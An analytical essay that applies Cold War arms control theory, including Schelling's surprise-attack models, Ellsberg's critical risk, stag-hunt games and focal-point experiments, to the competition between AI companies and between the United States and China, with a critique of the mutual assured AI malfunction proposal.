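# Cold War arms control theory as a toolkit for managing the AI race

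## The nuclear arms race, the AI race and the problem they share

Arms control, in the sense the term acquired around 1960, is cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. A small group of strategists, most of them American, developed its theory while the United States and the Soviet Union were building the first intercontinental nuclear missiles. The two governments deeply distrusted each other, and the strategists did not expect that to change, so they asked what the two could do together anyway. A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence, where a few companies compete to build the most capable systems and the governments of the United States and China treat the outcome as a matter of national power.

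### The nuclear arms race, 1957 to 1963

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A missile would take about half an hour to fly between the two countries, while a bomber took hours. American nuclear forces still consisted mostly of bombers parked at known airfields, which a missile salvo might destroy before they took off. The fear of such a surprise attack was itself dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its weapons if it waits has a reason to fire on a doubtful warning.

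In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in autumn 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) argued that an advantage in striking first makes war more likely even when both sides have it. He thought the weapons themselves caused much of this danger. They left less time for decisions and gave an advantage to whoever began the war, so that Americans and Russians alike were "trapped by our military technology".

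The United States also rushed to build missiles out of an exaggerated fear of the Soviet arsenal. In the late 1950s many American experts believed in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, a belief the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged by boasting about missile production. An American intelligence estimate of 1961 found four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*.

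The Eisenhower administration held talks on ending nuclear tests and on preventing surprise attack, but neither produced an agreement. Washington and Moscow also published plans for general and complete disarmament, but Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) that each arranged the steps in an order it knew the other would refuse. In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. During the thirteen-day crisis, the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any time before or since. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in exchange for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The next year, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty with Britain that confined nuclear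 tests to underground sites.

The ideas mostly predated the crisis. Sims notes in a history of the period that only a few civilian strategists worked on arms control between 1945 and 1950, and that the influential ones worked close to government, with access to secret information. By 1960 a larger group had gathered in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Schelling had helped to run the Marshall Plan and worked for a time at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, before joining Harvard's Center for International Affairs in 1959. He brought Morton Halperin, a young political scientist he had met on a visit to Yale. Their book, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), grew partly out of a 1960 summer study held by Harvard and MIT. According to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, officials of the new Kennedy administration had copies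 within two weeks of the inauguration, and some of them had sat in the seminar that discussed the draft chapters.

Hedley Bull and Charles Osgood matter as much here. Bull, an Australian who taught at the London School of Economics, published *The Control of the Arms Race* in 1961. Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, came to arms control from the study of tension and mistrust, and designed a method for one side to start reducing both without waiting for a treaty.

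Schelling and his colleagues had critics. The special issue of Daedalus (1960) that carried Schelling's essay also carried the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's case for unilateral disarmament, and the sociologist Irving Horowitz dismissed the group as "new civilian militarists". Tomas Rangil (2006) traces how Schelling, the economist Kenneth Boulding and the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport all grew frustrated with game theory as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had founded it. Its most developed part dealt with contests in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Nuclear war does not fit that model because both sides can lose, and the case for arms control rests on that possibility.

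### The AI race in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Google, which makes Gemini. China has dozens of developers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, Moonshot AI makes a model family called Kimi, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan also build models. Gul counts this as a Chinese strength, because no single failure would take the country out of the race. But it also makes limits harder to negotiate, because an agreement would have to cover dozens of companies rather than three, and the list keeps changing.

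The companies spend most of their money on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected America's largest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on it this year, about 2 percent of the country's GDP. In May 2025 the United States had nearly three in four of the world's advanced AI computing clusters. Chinese developers have less capital and face American export controls on advanced chips. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

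Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI disagree, and they shifted back and forth during 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. American government testers examined DeepSeek V4 in April and put it about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one set of coding tests, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found the same model well below the frontier at cyber tasks.

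In early October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. By the end of that month the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had revised its index to include harder engineering and research tasks and more tests that developers cannot see in advance. According to Qi's (2026) *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the best Chinese model fell from fourth in the world on the old version to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the revision is fair. In late November Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible lag at up to nine months. A US lead of seven to nine months fits most of this evidence, and the lead looks larger on tests that are harder or more secret. Still,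 a government that wanted to believe in either a 3 percent gap or a widening one could have found a figure to support its view within the same month, and the Cold War belief in a missile gap began with less evidence than that.

The AI race consists of two contests, which differ in who is competing and what could restrain them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares both with events of 1957 to 1962. He likens the contest among a handful of companies to Mafia families fighting over the narcotics trade, and the contest between two superpowers to the lead-up to the Cuban missile crisis. The Mafia comparison is only partly apt, because AI companies do lawful business under a government that can license, fine or forbid what they do. No government has such power over Washington and Beijing, though Washington announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents in September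 2026. Companies also face the risk that competition law will treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as collusion.

The race between AI companies and the race between the United States and China also reinforce each other. American companies that want to go faster can cite competition with China, and American officials who want to beat China need the companies to go faster. Ferguson describes a political action committee, backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, that opposes AI rules, arguing that they would help China overtake the United States.

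*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, examines the dangers of a race to build AGI, a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as a person. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the potential harm grows with the power of the product, from a faulty chatbot to a catastrophic accident or help with a biological weapon. He also fears that the surprise-attack problem could return with a different trigger, because a state that believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may decide to strike first. James Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that AI could ever disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, but Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a false belief could start the same war.

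Ferguson expects the pre-emption to take another form, a Chinese move to control the Taiwan Strait and with it TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He quotes China's head of state security on the need to research and prevent risks from frontier technologies, but this is weak evidence that China plans to seize the strait or TSMC.

### Two games and a dilemma

Game theorists use two small models to describe situations like these. In both, players A and B choose at the same time whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with 4 the best outcome and 1 the worst. The first model is the prisoner's dilemma.

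| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. Both race and get 2 each, although each could have had 3 if both had held back.

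The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag together only if nobody runs off after a hare. Its table is the same as the first, except that the 3 and the 4 are swapped.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player now likes joint restraint best. A holds back if it is sure that B will too, but races if it suspects that B will race, because racing then yields 2 and holding back yields 1. Joint restraint and a mutual race can both sustain themselves, and which one occurs depends on how confident each player is that the other will hold back.

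How confident A must be that B will hold back depends on the payoffs. If we treat the payoffs as amounts and let *p* be the probability that B holds back, A earns an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, by holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, by racing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −7 instead of 1, the threshold rises to nine-tenths, and a player who is 80 percent sure that the rival will hold back will still race. In the prisoner's dilemma, A earns exactly one point more by racing whatever the value of *p*, so no amount of confidence makes holding back the better choice.

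The remedy for a race depends on whether it resembles a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, it can be enough to let the players see each other's conduct or to reduce the harm from misplaced trust. In a prisoner's dilemma, such reassurance achieves nothing on its own, and somebody has to change the payoffs by punishing the player who races or shrinking the prize. Repeating the game is one way to change them, because a player who races now can lose the other's restraint later. Schelling saw an example in the informal halt in nuclear testing in force when he wrote, in which each side abstained and would probably resume if the other did. The prospect of losing future restraint can deter a player only if that player cares about the future rounds, and one who expects a single decisive lead to settle the AI race for good has much less reason to care.

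People disagree about the AI race largely because they would assign different payoffs in the table. Someone who thinks advanced AI will obey its makers and give them lasting dominance gives the top payoff, 4, to racing alone. Someone who thinks a hasty winner may lose control of the system or provoke an attack gives it to joint restraint. Sarah Kreps challenges both views, arguing that the long, murky period before AGI is the dangerous part and that a faster, more transparent race might steady relations. If both governments ranked joint racing above joint restraint, there would be no dilemma for arms control to solve. But her argument depends on transparency, and a hard race encourages secrecy early on.

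Two sides that would both prefer restraint can still frighten each other into abandoning it. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. What one side does to feel safe makes the other less safe, even if neither is an aggressor. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments do not set its rules, and it wants tighter limits on China's access to American compute. This is coherent as a defensive programme, but from Beijing it looks like an attempt by the stronger side to make its advantage permanent. Ferguson calls the resulting Chinese insecurity rational.

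Software makes the problem worse because so much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, or both harmless and dangerous ones. Its purpose is therefore harder to judge than that of a missile in a silo. In 2026 an Anthropic model called Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Engineers can use such a discovery to repair the system, and attackers can use it to crash every machine that runs it.

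Work on these dangers has developed largely apart from the older strategic literature. AI safety writing here means work on catastrophic AI risk by alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and by AI governance institutes, AI company staff and contributors to online forums such as LessWrong. These writers have proposed pauses, hotlines, inspections and mutual threats, sometimes referring to the Cold War. Which of the strategists' tools have they borrowed or reinvented? Which have they overlooked? And which fail to transfer because the thing to be limited is software that hospitals, banks and armies all want to run?

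## Arms control as cooperation between enemies

Schelling and Halperin based *Strategy and Arms Control* on the claim that potential enemies share an interest in how both of them arm. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1991), in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, recalls how strange this sounded in the late 1950s. Even committed cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things, but most people thought the conflict was sharpest in military policy. With the McCarthy years fresh in memory, an American who looked for common ground there risked seeming soft on communism.

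### The argument, premise by premise

Both sides can lose a nuclear war, and two governments that understand this may still end up fighting one. Schelling listed false alarm, panic, misunderstanding, loss of control and the actions of a third party among the possible causes. Each side therefore has an interest in the other's warning systems and chain of command working well, since a faulty Soviet radar that reports an attack endangers the United States too.

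The next premise is that weapons like the exposed American bombers can themselves cause such a war. A government with missiles that the enemy cannot find, by contrast, can wait until the facts are clear. Governments choose their weapons and where to put them, so they can reduce this part of the danger even while their political quarrel continues.

A limit can therefore serve both sides without trust or friendship, like the informal halt in nuclear testing. Schelling thought a show of trust could even get in the way, because governments that pretend to believe each other find it hard to think clearly about what they have in common. He pointed to earlier despots, who exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. Sharing the glass protected a guest even if he was certain his host would like to poison him.

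Schelling and Halperin concluded that arms control and defence policy have largely the same goals. A general who wants safer missiles and more reliable warning wants much of what an arms controller wants, and can get some of it more easily if the enemy makes the same improvements. Jervis notes that this overlap depends on what one thinks prevents war. Someone who thinks a country deters its enemy by being able to defeat it will want the enemy's missiles to be vulnerable, and many of the later objections to arms control rest on that belief.

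### Three aims and many methods

Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control includes three aims: making war less likely, less costly to prepare for and less destructive. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes it alongside several forgotten alternatives. The three aims can conflict. If the fear of total war keeps two sides from fighting small wars, an agreement that makes escalation less likely may make small wars more likely. Schelling and Halperin recognized this and thought the trade-off could be reasonable.

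None of the three aims requires fewer weapons. Supporters of disarmament usually defended a limited measure as a step towards a world without arms. Schelling instead wanted to judge each measure by whether it made the military situation more stable, and he warned that this kind of arms control might cost money rather than save it.

Having more weapons is sometimes safer. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate severely. Each missile an attacker fires has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles.

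| Missiles the defender owns | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | one-half | just over 200 |
| 400 | three-quarters | more than 800 |
| 800 | seven-eighths | more than 2,400 |

When both sides have 200 missiles, one can threaten the other by hiding a few extra, but when both have 800, it needs three times as many as its rival, so small-scale cheating achieves nothing. Schelling called this a greatly simplified view and did not offer it as a general argument for arms races. The calculation also changes when a missile carries several warheads, because one launch can then destroy several missiles on the ground.

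Robert Bowie, another contributor to the debates of 1960, confined the term "arms control" to agreements among several powers, but Schelling and Halperin also included unwritten understandings and steps that one side takes alone. Schelling suggested that the two countries might let each other build radar posts on their soil. They might forgo the tests that would show whether a missile could destroy a hardened silo, since an attacker unsure of the result has less reason to strike. They might even agree not to use certain kinds of surveillance, since keeping missiles on railway wagons hidden would make both sides safer.

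Schelling admitted that such measures are hard to judge. A reconnaissance satellite can warn a defender or find targets for an attacker, and the balance may change within a year of signing. Splitting a broad agreement into narrow ones creates another difficulty, because each narrow measure tends to favour one side, while in a large package the biases partly cancel out. Negotiators on AI face both problems, and AI changes faster than missiles did.

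### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling had worked on the central danger since *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). His example was an armed householder who meets an armed burglar downstairs at night. Both would prefer that nobody fired. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may expect this and shoot first.

A numerical example makes it easier to see when fear leads a side to attack. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

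| | Rival holds | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold** | 4 | 0 |
| **You strike** | 3 | 1 |

This is another stag hunt. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds, holding is worth 4*p* on average and striking is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding is at least as good as striking when *p* is one-half or more.

Suppose that both sides acquire more accurate missiles, and the payoff for striking a rival who holds rises from 3 to 3.8. Striking is then worth 1 + 2.8*p*, and holding is better only when *p* is above about 0.83. A government that is 75 percent sure its rival will hold would have held before the change but would strike after it, even though neither government has become more aggressive and peace is still the best outcome for both.

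Crisis stability means that neither side gains enough from moving first for fear of the other to tempt it to do so. In the model, a crisis lowers *p*, and stability depends on how far *p* can fall before striking becomes the better choice. Governments can improve stability by making a first strike less rewarding. If each side moves its missiles to submarines and the payoff for striking first drops to 1, holding is best as long as *p* is above one-quarter. Governments can also make going second less disastrous. If the side that waits gets 1 instead of 0 when the rival strikes, holding is never worse than striking.

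Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, analyzed the same problem in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He defined a "critical risk" as the probability of an enemy strike at which a government is indifferent between waiting and striking. In the table above, it is one-half, and with the more accurate missiles it falls to one-sixth. Ellsberg's formula gives lower figures because he assumed that a government that decides to strike will strike first, even if its rival was also planning to attack. If *W* is the payoff when no war occurs, *F* the payoff for striking first and *S* the payoff for being struck first, the critical risk is (*W* − *F*)/(*W* − *S*). With payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, it is one-quarter. If *F* rises to 3.8, it falls to one-twentieth, so a 6 percent suspicion would justify an attack.

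Ellsberg used this reasoning against a plan to put slow, unprotected medium-range missiles in Europe. The missiles would have added little to America's power to retaliate, because a Soviet first strike could easily destroy them, but they would have made an American first strike much stronger. Soviet leaders would therefore have had more to lose by waiting, and their critical risk would have fallen. The missiles in Turkey that Kennedy later traded away were of this kind.

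Less intuitively, Schelling found that a small chance of attack need not grow as each side worries about the other's worry. He gave peace a value of 1, launching a surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5 and simultaneous attack 0, and supposed that each side had a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by mistake. When that chance is 20 percent for each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait and the risk does not grow. At 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. With these payoffs, both sides switch from waiting to attacking at 50 percent, and the risk does not rise gradually before then.

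Schelling found a spiral when he assumed that people were nervous rather than calculating, so that each person's fear directly raised the chance that they would shoot. He thought a government that decides by majority vote could behave similarly. Between calm, calculating leaders, however, a relationship can look stable until a modest change in weapons or suspicion makes it unstable.

He also showed that a country can gain by giving up its ability to launch a surprise attack. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business. By the same reasoning, a government might sensibly pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

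### The three aims applied to AI

An AI race can end badly without anyone fighting, so arms control's aim of avoiding an unwanted war needs adapting. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr discusses three dangers that could replace nuclear war as the outcome to avoid: a decisive military advantage for one state, terrorist use of AI, and the loss of human control over an AI system. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at most tasks.

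The theory applies directly to a war that breaks out because one government fears the other's AI. It fits loss of control over AI less well. Both sides could lose from it, so they share an interest in preventing it, but the surprise-attack model does not describe how it would happen. One developer could cause the disaster without any action by its rivals, and countries that had held back would still suffer. The closest parallel to a first-strike advantage is the reward for finishing first, because a larger reward makes developers more tempted to skip tests. American and Chinese interests overlap most on terrorism, one of Schelling's third-party dangers.

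Companies have no counterpart to a disarming strike, because they do not bomb each other's data centres. But they may rush out a product because they expect a competitor to do so. A common rule on testing could reduce that pressure, but hardening a company against attack would not.

The aim of limiting damage applies easily to AI. Mazarr's proposals include stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure, and plans for recovering from disasters and running services in a degraded state. A country can do most of this alone, and better-protected hospitals and power grids threaten nobody. These measures would help whether the harm came from a rival state, a criminal group or a malfunctioning model.

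Saving money is the weakest of the three aims. Missiles earn nothing in peacetime, so if two countries both build fewer, both save. Schelling counted only the spending on each side that cancels out the other's. American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute this year, but that money also buys services that customers want, and neither government would regard all of it as waste. The part that cancels out is limited to capacity that companies buy early only because their rivals are buying, and the risks they take when they cut testing short to keep up. This gives a modest reason to limit compute and a better one to agree on minimum testing.

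### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The AI proposal that draws most openly on nuclear deterrence is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They suppose that one state is heading for sole possession of superintelligence. Its rivals are in danger if it loses control of the system, and also if it keeps control, because it could then dominate them. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project by quietly degrading the model's training or, if necessary, damaging the buildings where it runs. Since every state can foresee this, none makes the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack without being ruined in return.

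Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In his account, nuclear peace held because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, and each kept enough protected weapons to retaliate. MAIM instead relies on the threat of a first strike. Schelling's distinction between weapons suited to striking first and weapons suited to striking back supports the objection, because sabotage has to happen before the rival's project succeeds, and a state that waits too long may lose the chance.

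Ellsberg's formula gives the level of suspicion at which a government does better to sabotage a rival than to wait. Suppose it values continued rough equality at 4, the situation after successful sabotage at 3, and a rival's breakout, meaning a secret or sudden dash for a decisive lead, at 0. Waiting is better only while the chance of a breakout is below 25 percent. If a cyberattack can be carried out easily and deniably, so that sabotage is worth 3.8, the limit drops to 5 percent, and no intelligence service could easily rule out a 5 percent chance that a rival was hiding a large project. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. Easy and effective sabotage makes the threat believable, but it also makes a government more willing to act on a slight suspicion.

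Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier also raised practical objections, and they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and they saw no obvious point in AI development at which an attack would become justified. They also thought a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably prevent the strike.

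Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that they had meant the comparison with MAD loosely and that the case for MAIM does not depend on it. This addresses the complaint that MAIM is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, but not the hair trigger, which follows from the structure of the threat rather than from the comparison.

Schelling's work offers MAIM's supporters a better answer to the objection about thresholds. He described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper the further one goes, on which nobody knows exactly where he will slip. A threat based on this risk needs no clear line. A state pushing towards AI dominance would not know which step would provoke an attack, and the rising risk might slow it down. But Schelling also found it harder to make an adversary stop something than to keep him from starting it, because the side making the threat then has to act first.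 American and Chinese companies are already training ever more capable models, so a state using MAIM to halt a project would face the harder task.

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines mutual promises not to attack AI projects with good intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and broad resilience. He concedes that the promises would be hard to believe on their own. He also wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden parts of its AI infrastructure. This is less clearly stabilising than concealing missiles, which is reassuring because hidden missiles are useful for retaliation. Concealing data centres would make an attack less rewarding, but it would also make a breakout easier to hide and inspection harder.

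The choice between the two proposals depends largely on how quickly a lead can grow. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one side a decisive advantage. If he is right, a government that falls behind has time to respond and little reason to attack. If a lead of a few months could become permanent, the promises he proposes would be much harder to keep, and the government that was behind would be tempted to attack, as Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. Even then, MAIM would do more to explain why war might break out than to prevent it.

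### The critics and the defence

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, attacked arms control as a whole in *House of Cards* (1992). His "arms control paradox" holds that the more strongly states are inclined to fight each other, the less interest they have in agreements that would prevent it. As Sibylle Bauer puts it in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, states can then have arms control only when they do not need it. David Trachtenberg's *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) applies the same reasoning to China and Russia today. It argues that both want to overturn the international order that Americans call stable, so they will not accept meaningful limits on the forces they need to do so. Trachtenberg also argues that arms controllers mistake a symptom for a cause, and cites Ronald Reagan's remark that countries arm because they mistrust each other, not the other way round.

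Part of the record supports Gray. Jervis, writing as the Cold War ended, thought the unprecedented progress of those years owed more to the liberalisation of the Soviet Union than to clever proposals or new technology. But Washington and Moscow agreed on the direct communications link and the test ban in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, while they were still bitter rivals. Even in the Second World War, the two sides refrained from using poison gas on each other's forces.

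The paradox is persuasive only if a hostile government also wants war. A government can want to displace its rival and still fear nuclear war, and a crisis may intensify both feelings. Gray's argument therefore works better against agreements that would settle who is stronger than against modest ones that prevent accidents. In defence of arms control, Bauer points out that its methods have broadened to include exchanges of information and other steps short of limits on weapons. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* accepts that the United States, Russia and China currently prefer to compete for advantage, and proposes starting with overtures, in words and actions, that test each rival's intentions. This at least tries to establish the rivals' aims, which Trachtenberg treats as known.

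Schelling himself complained in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (1985) that negotiators had shifted their attention from the character of weapons to their numbers. They tried to match totals and category limits, although equal numbers of vulnerable missiles can be more dangerous than unequal numbers of safe ones. His complaint was about how governments had used the theory and did not undermine the theory itself. It also applies to AI. A cap on the number of chips or the size of a training run would be easy to state, but its effect on the danger would depend on what the chips were doing and who could attack them.

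The historian Francis Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, goes further and questions whether stability was the right goal. He begins with a contradiction in Schelling's work. Schelling wanted to remove the risk of unintended war, but he also advised President Kennedy on how to exploit it. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should serve to frighten and bargain with the Soviet leadership, with the destruction of targets as a side effect. Paul Nitze, a senior American official, later explained that this approach was flawed because if one side used three weapons, the other might use six, and eventually somebody would decide to launch a full first strike.

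American commitments made the contradiction hard to avoid. The United States had promised to defend West Germany against larger conventional forces, partly so that West Germany would not build its own bomb. To make the promise believable, Washington had to threaten to use nuclear weapons first, but complete stability between the superpowers would have made that threat empty.

Gavin also argues that the strategists misread history. They saw Pearl Harbor as an attack without warning, but American and Japanese leaders had understood for months that their diplomatic positions made war very likely. They saw 1914 as a war that mobilisation timetables had forced on unwilling governments, while most historians now emphasise deliberate political choices. Stability did not reliably improve relations either. In 1963 the superpowers reached an understanding over Berlin and West German nuclear weapons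 while the United States still had a large nuclear advantage. They signed treaties limiting missiles and missile defences in 1972, but then competed in accuracy and stealth, and relations got worse. Gavin concludes that political settlements have to come before limits on technology. He extends the lesson to AI, suggesting that what states want to do with a new technology may matter more than which technology they have.

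*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) helps to explain why such disputes rarely end. Much of the literature refers to "peace" or "stability" without showing how limiting a particular weapon makes war less likely, so the two camps often fail to address each other's arguments. The surprise-attack model at least specifies a mechanism, so researchers can ask how often it has operated.

Jervis concedes that it is hard to name even one war that both sides would have called off as soon as it began, and that the focus on vulnerable weapons is excessively mechanistic. But he denies that arms controllers ever thought vulnerable weapons could cause a war between countries with no quarrel. Nobody worried that American missiles could destroy British ones. He also thinks the theory is most useful where war would be most destructive. If a war would ruin both sides, neither has an obvious reason to start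 one unless it believes that war is coming anyway and that going first is better than going second. The Cuban missile crisis came uncomfortably close to that. A Soviet officer on the island shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft against Moscow's wishes, which convinced Kennedy that the confrontation had become too dangerous to continue. Gavin's examples of deliberate war all come from before nuclear weapons, so they are weaker evidence about this danger than he suggests.

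Jervis's most useful correction to the model concerns how much each side values continued peace, which gets little attention in the usual comparison of striking first with striking second. Suppose a government expects its position to deteriorate steadily, so that peace is worth 3.2 to it instead of 4. With the other payoffs unchanged from the first table, it now needs to be about 83 percent sure that its rival will wait before it will wait too, the same threshold as if both sides had acquired more accurate missiles. Export controls that seem likely to keep China permanently behind in AI could have this effect. They might slow Chinese development and still make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that expects its position to worsen in peacetime has less reason to preserve peace.

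## Focal points and unspoken limits

Rivals who would both gain from a limit still have to settle on the same one, and often they cannot discuss it. In wartime they may have no way to communicate, and before a war each may worry that an offer to negotiate will look like eagerness to give in. Schelling thought they could still reach limits through tacit bargaining, which relies on conduct and expectation rather than explicit agreement.

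### How people guess the same thing

A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not arranged where to meet. Each will go wherever they think the other will go, so they need a place so obvious that each can be sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such a place a focal point, an option that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to find it salient. Each person's choice depends on "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do".

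Schelling tried some puzzles on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner named the same side. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails, so two of them drawn at random would match about three times in four. He also told people to meet a stranger in New York City, but not where or when. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains run into Grand Central, and he noted that this may have influenced the answers.

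Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, repeated such games under controlled conditions with 178 people, asking some to pick any answer they liked and others to try to match a partner. According to Abitbol (2009), in *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, the first group agreed more often than chance would predict, and the second agreed more often still, with 87 percent choosing heads. People therefore agree partly because the same answer occurs to them first and partly because they reason about one another.

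Both sources of agreement depend on shared experience. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Dutch and English players each saw a list of four capitals and one lesser city. The most common Dutch choice, at 44 percent, was Mannheim, the odd one out. In England, 61 percent chose Paris, the most famous city on their list. Each rule works among people who share it, but players using different rules would often fail to match. American and Chinese officials could have the same trouble, although Schelling was struck by how easily the two countries recognised the same limits in the Korean War.

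### When the prizes are unequal

Rivals usually care which option they converge on. In another version of heads or tails, Schelling gave player A $3 and player B $2 if both chose heads, and the reverse if both chose tails. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, who gave up the larger prize because they expected A to choose heads. Schelling concluded that the disadvantaged side will often accept a focal point because it has no better option. But his figures imply that two such players would match only about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they tossed coins.

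He got a more striking result with a map on which two commanders each had to choose a line for their troops to occupy. If the lines overlapped or left a gap, the troops would clash. Most players chose the river. The fifteen who avoided it drew fourteen different lines, so a player who disliked the river had almost no chance of agreeing with the enemy on another line.

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested how unequal prizes can be before a focal point stops helping players coordinate. Two students each chose X or Y and won money only if they matched. When the prizes were unequal, one player did better if both chose X and the other if both chose Y. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports the chance that two randomly drawn players would match.

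| Prizes for a match | Chance of matching |
|---|---|
| $5 each | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 47% |

A ten-cent difference between the two players' prizes reduced coordination more than a five-dollar difference did. When the difference was ten cents, the players who stood to gain more from X were less likely to choose it than their partners were, as if each side were giving way to the other. With larger differences, most players on both sides chose the option with the better prize for themselves. In every game with unequal prizes, players would have coordinated more often by tossing coins.

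Higher stakes did not help players coordinate when their payoffs differed. In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) offered British students up to £18 for a single choice between A and B. The chance of matching was 95.8 percent when a match paid each player £15, but 49.7 percent when it paid one player £15 and the other £18.

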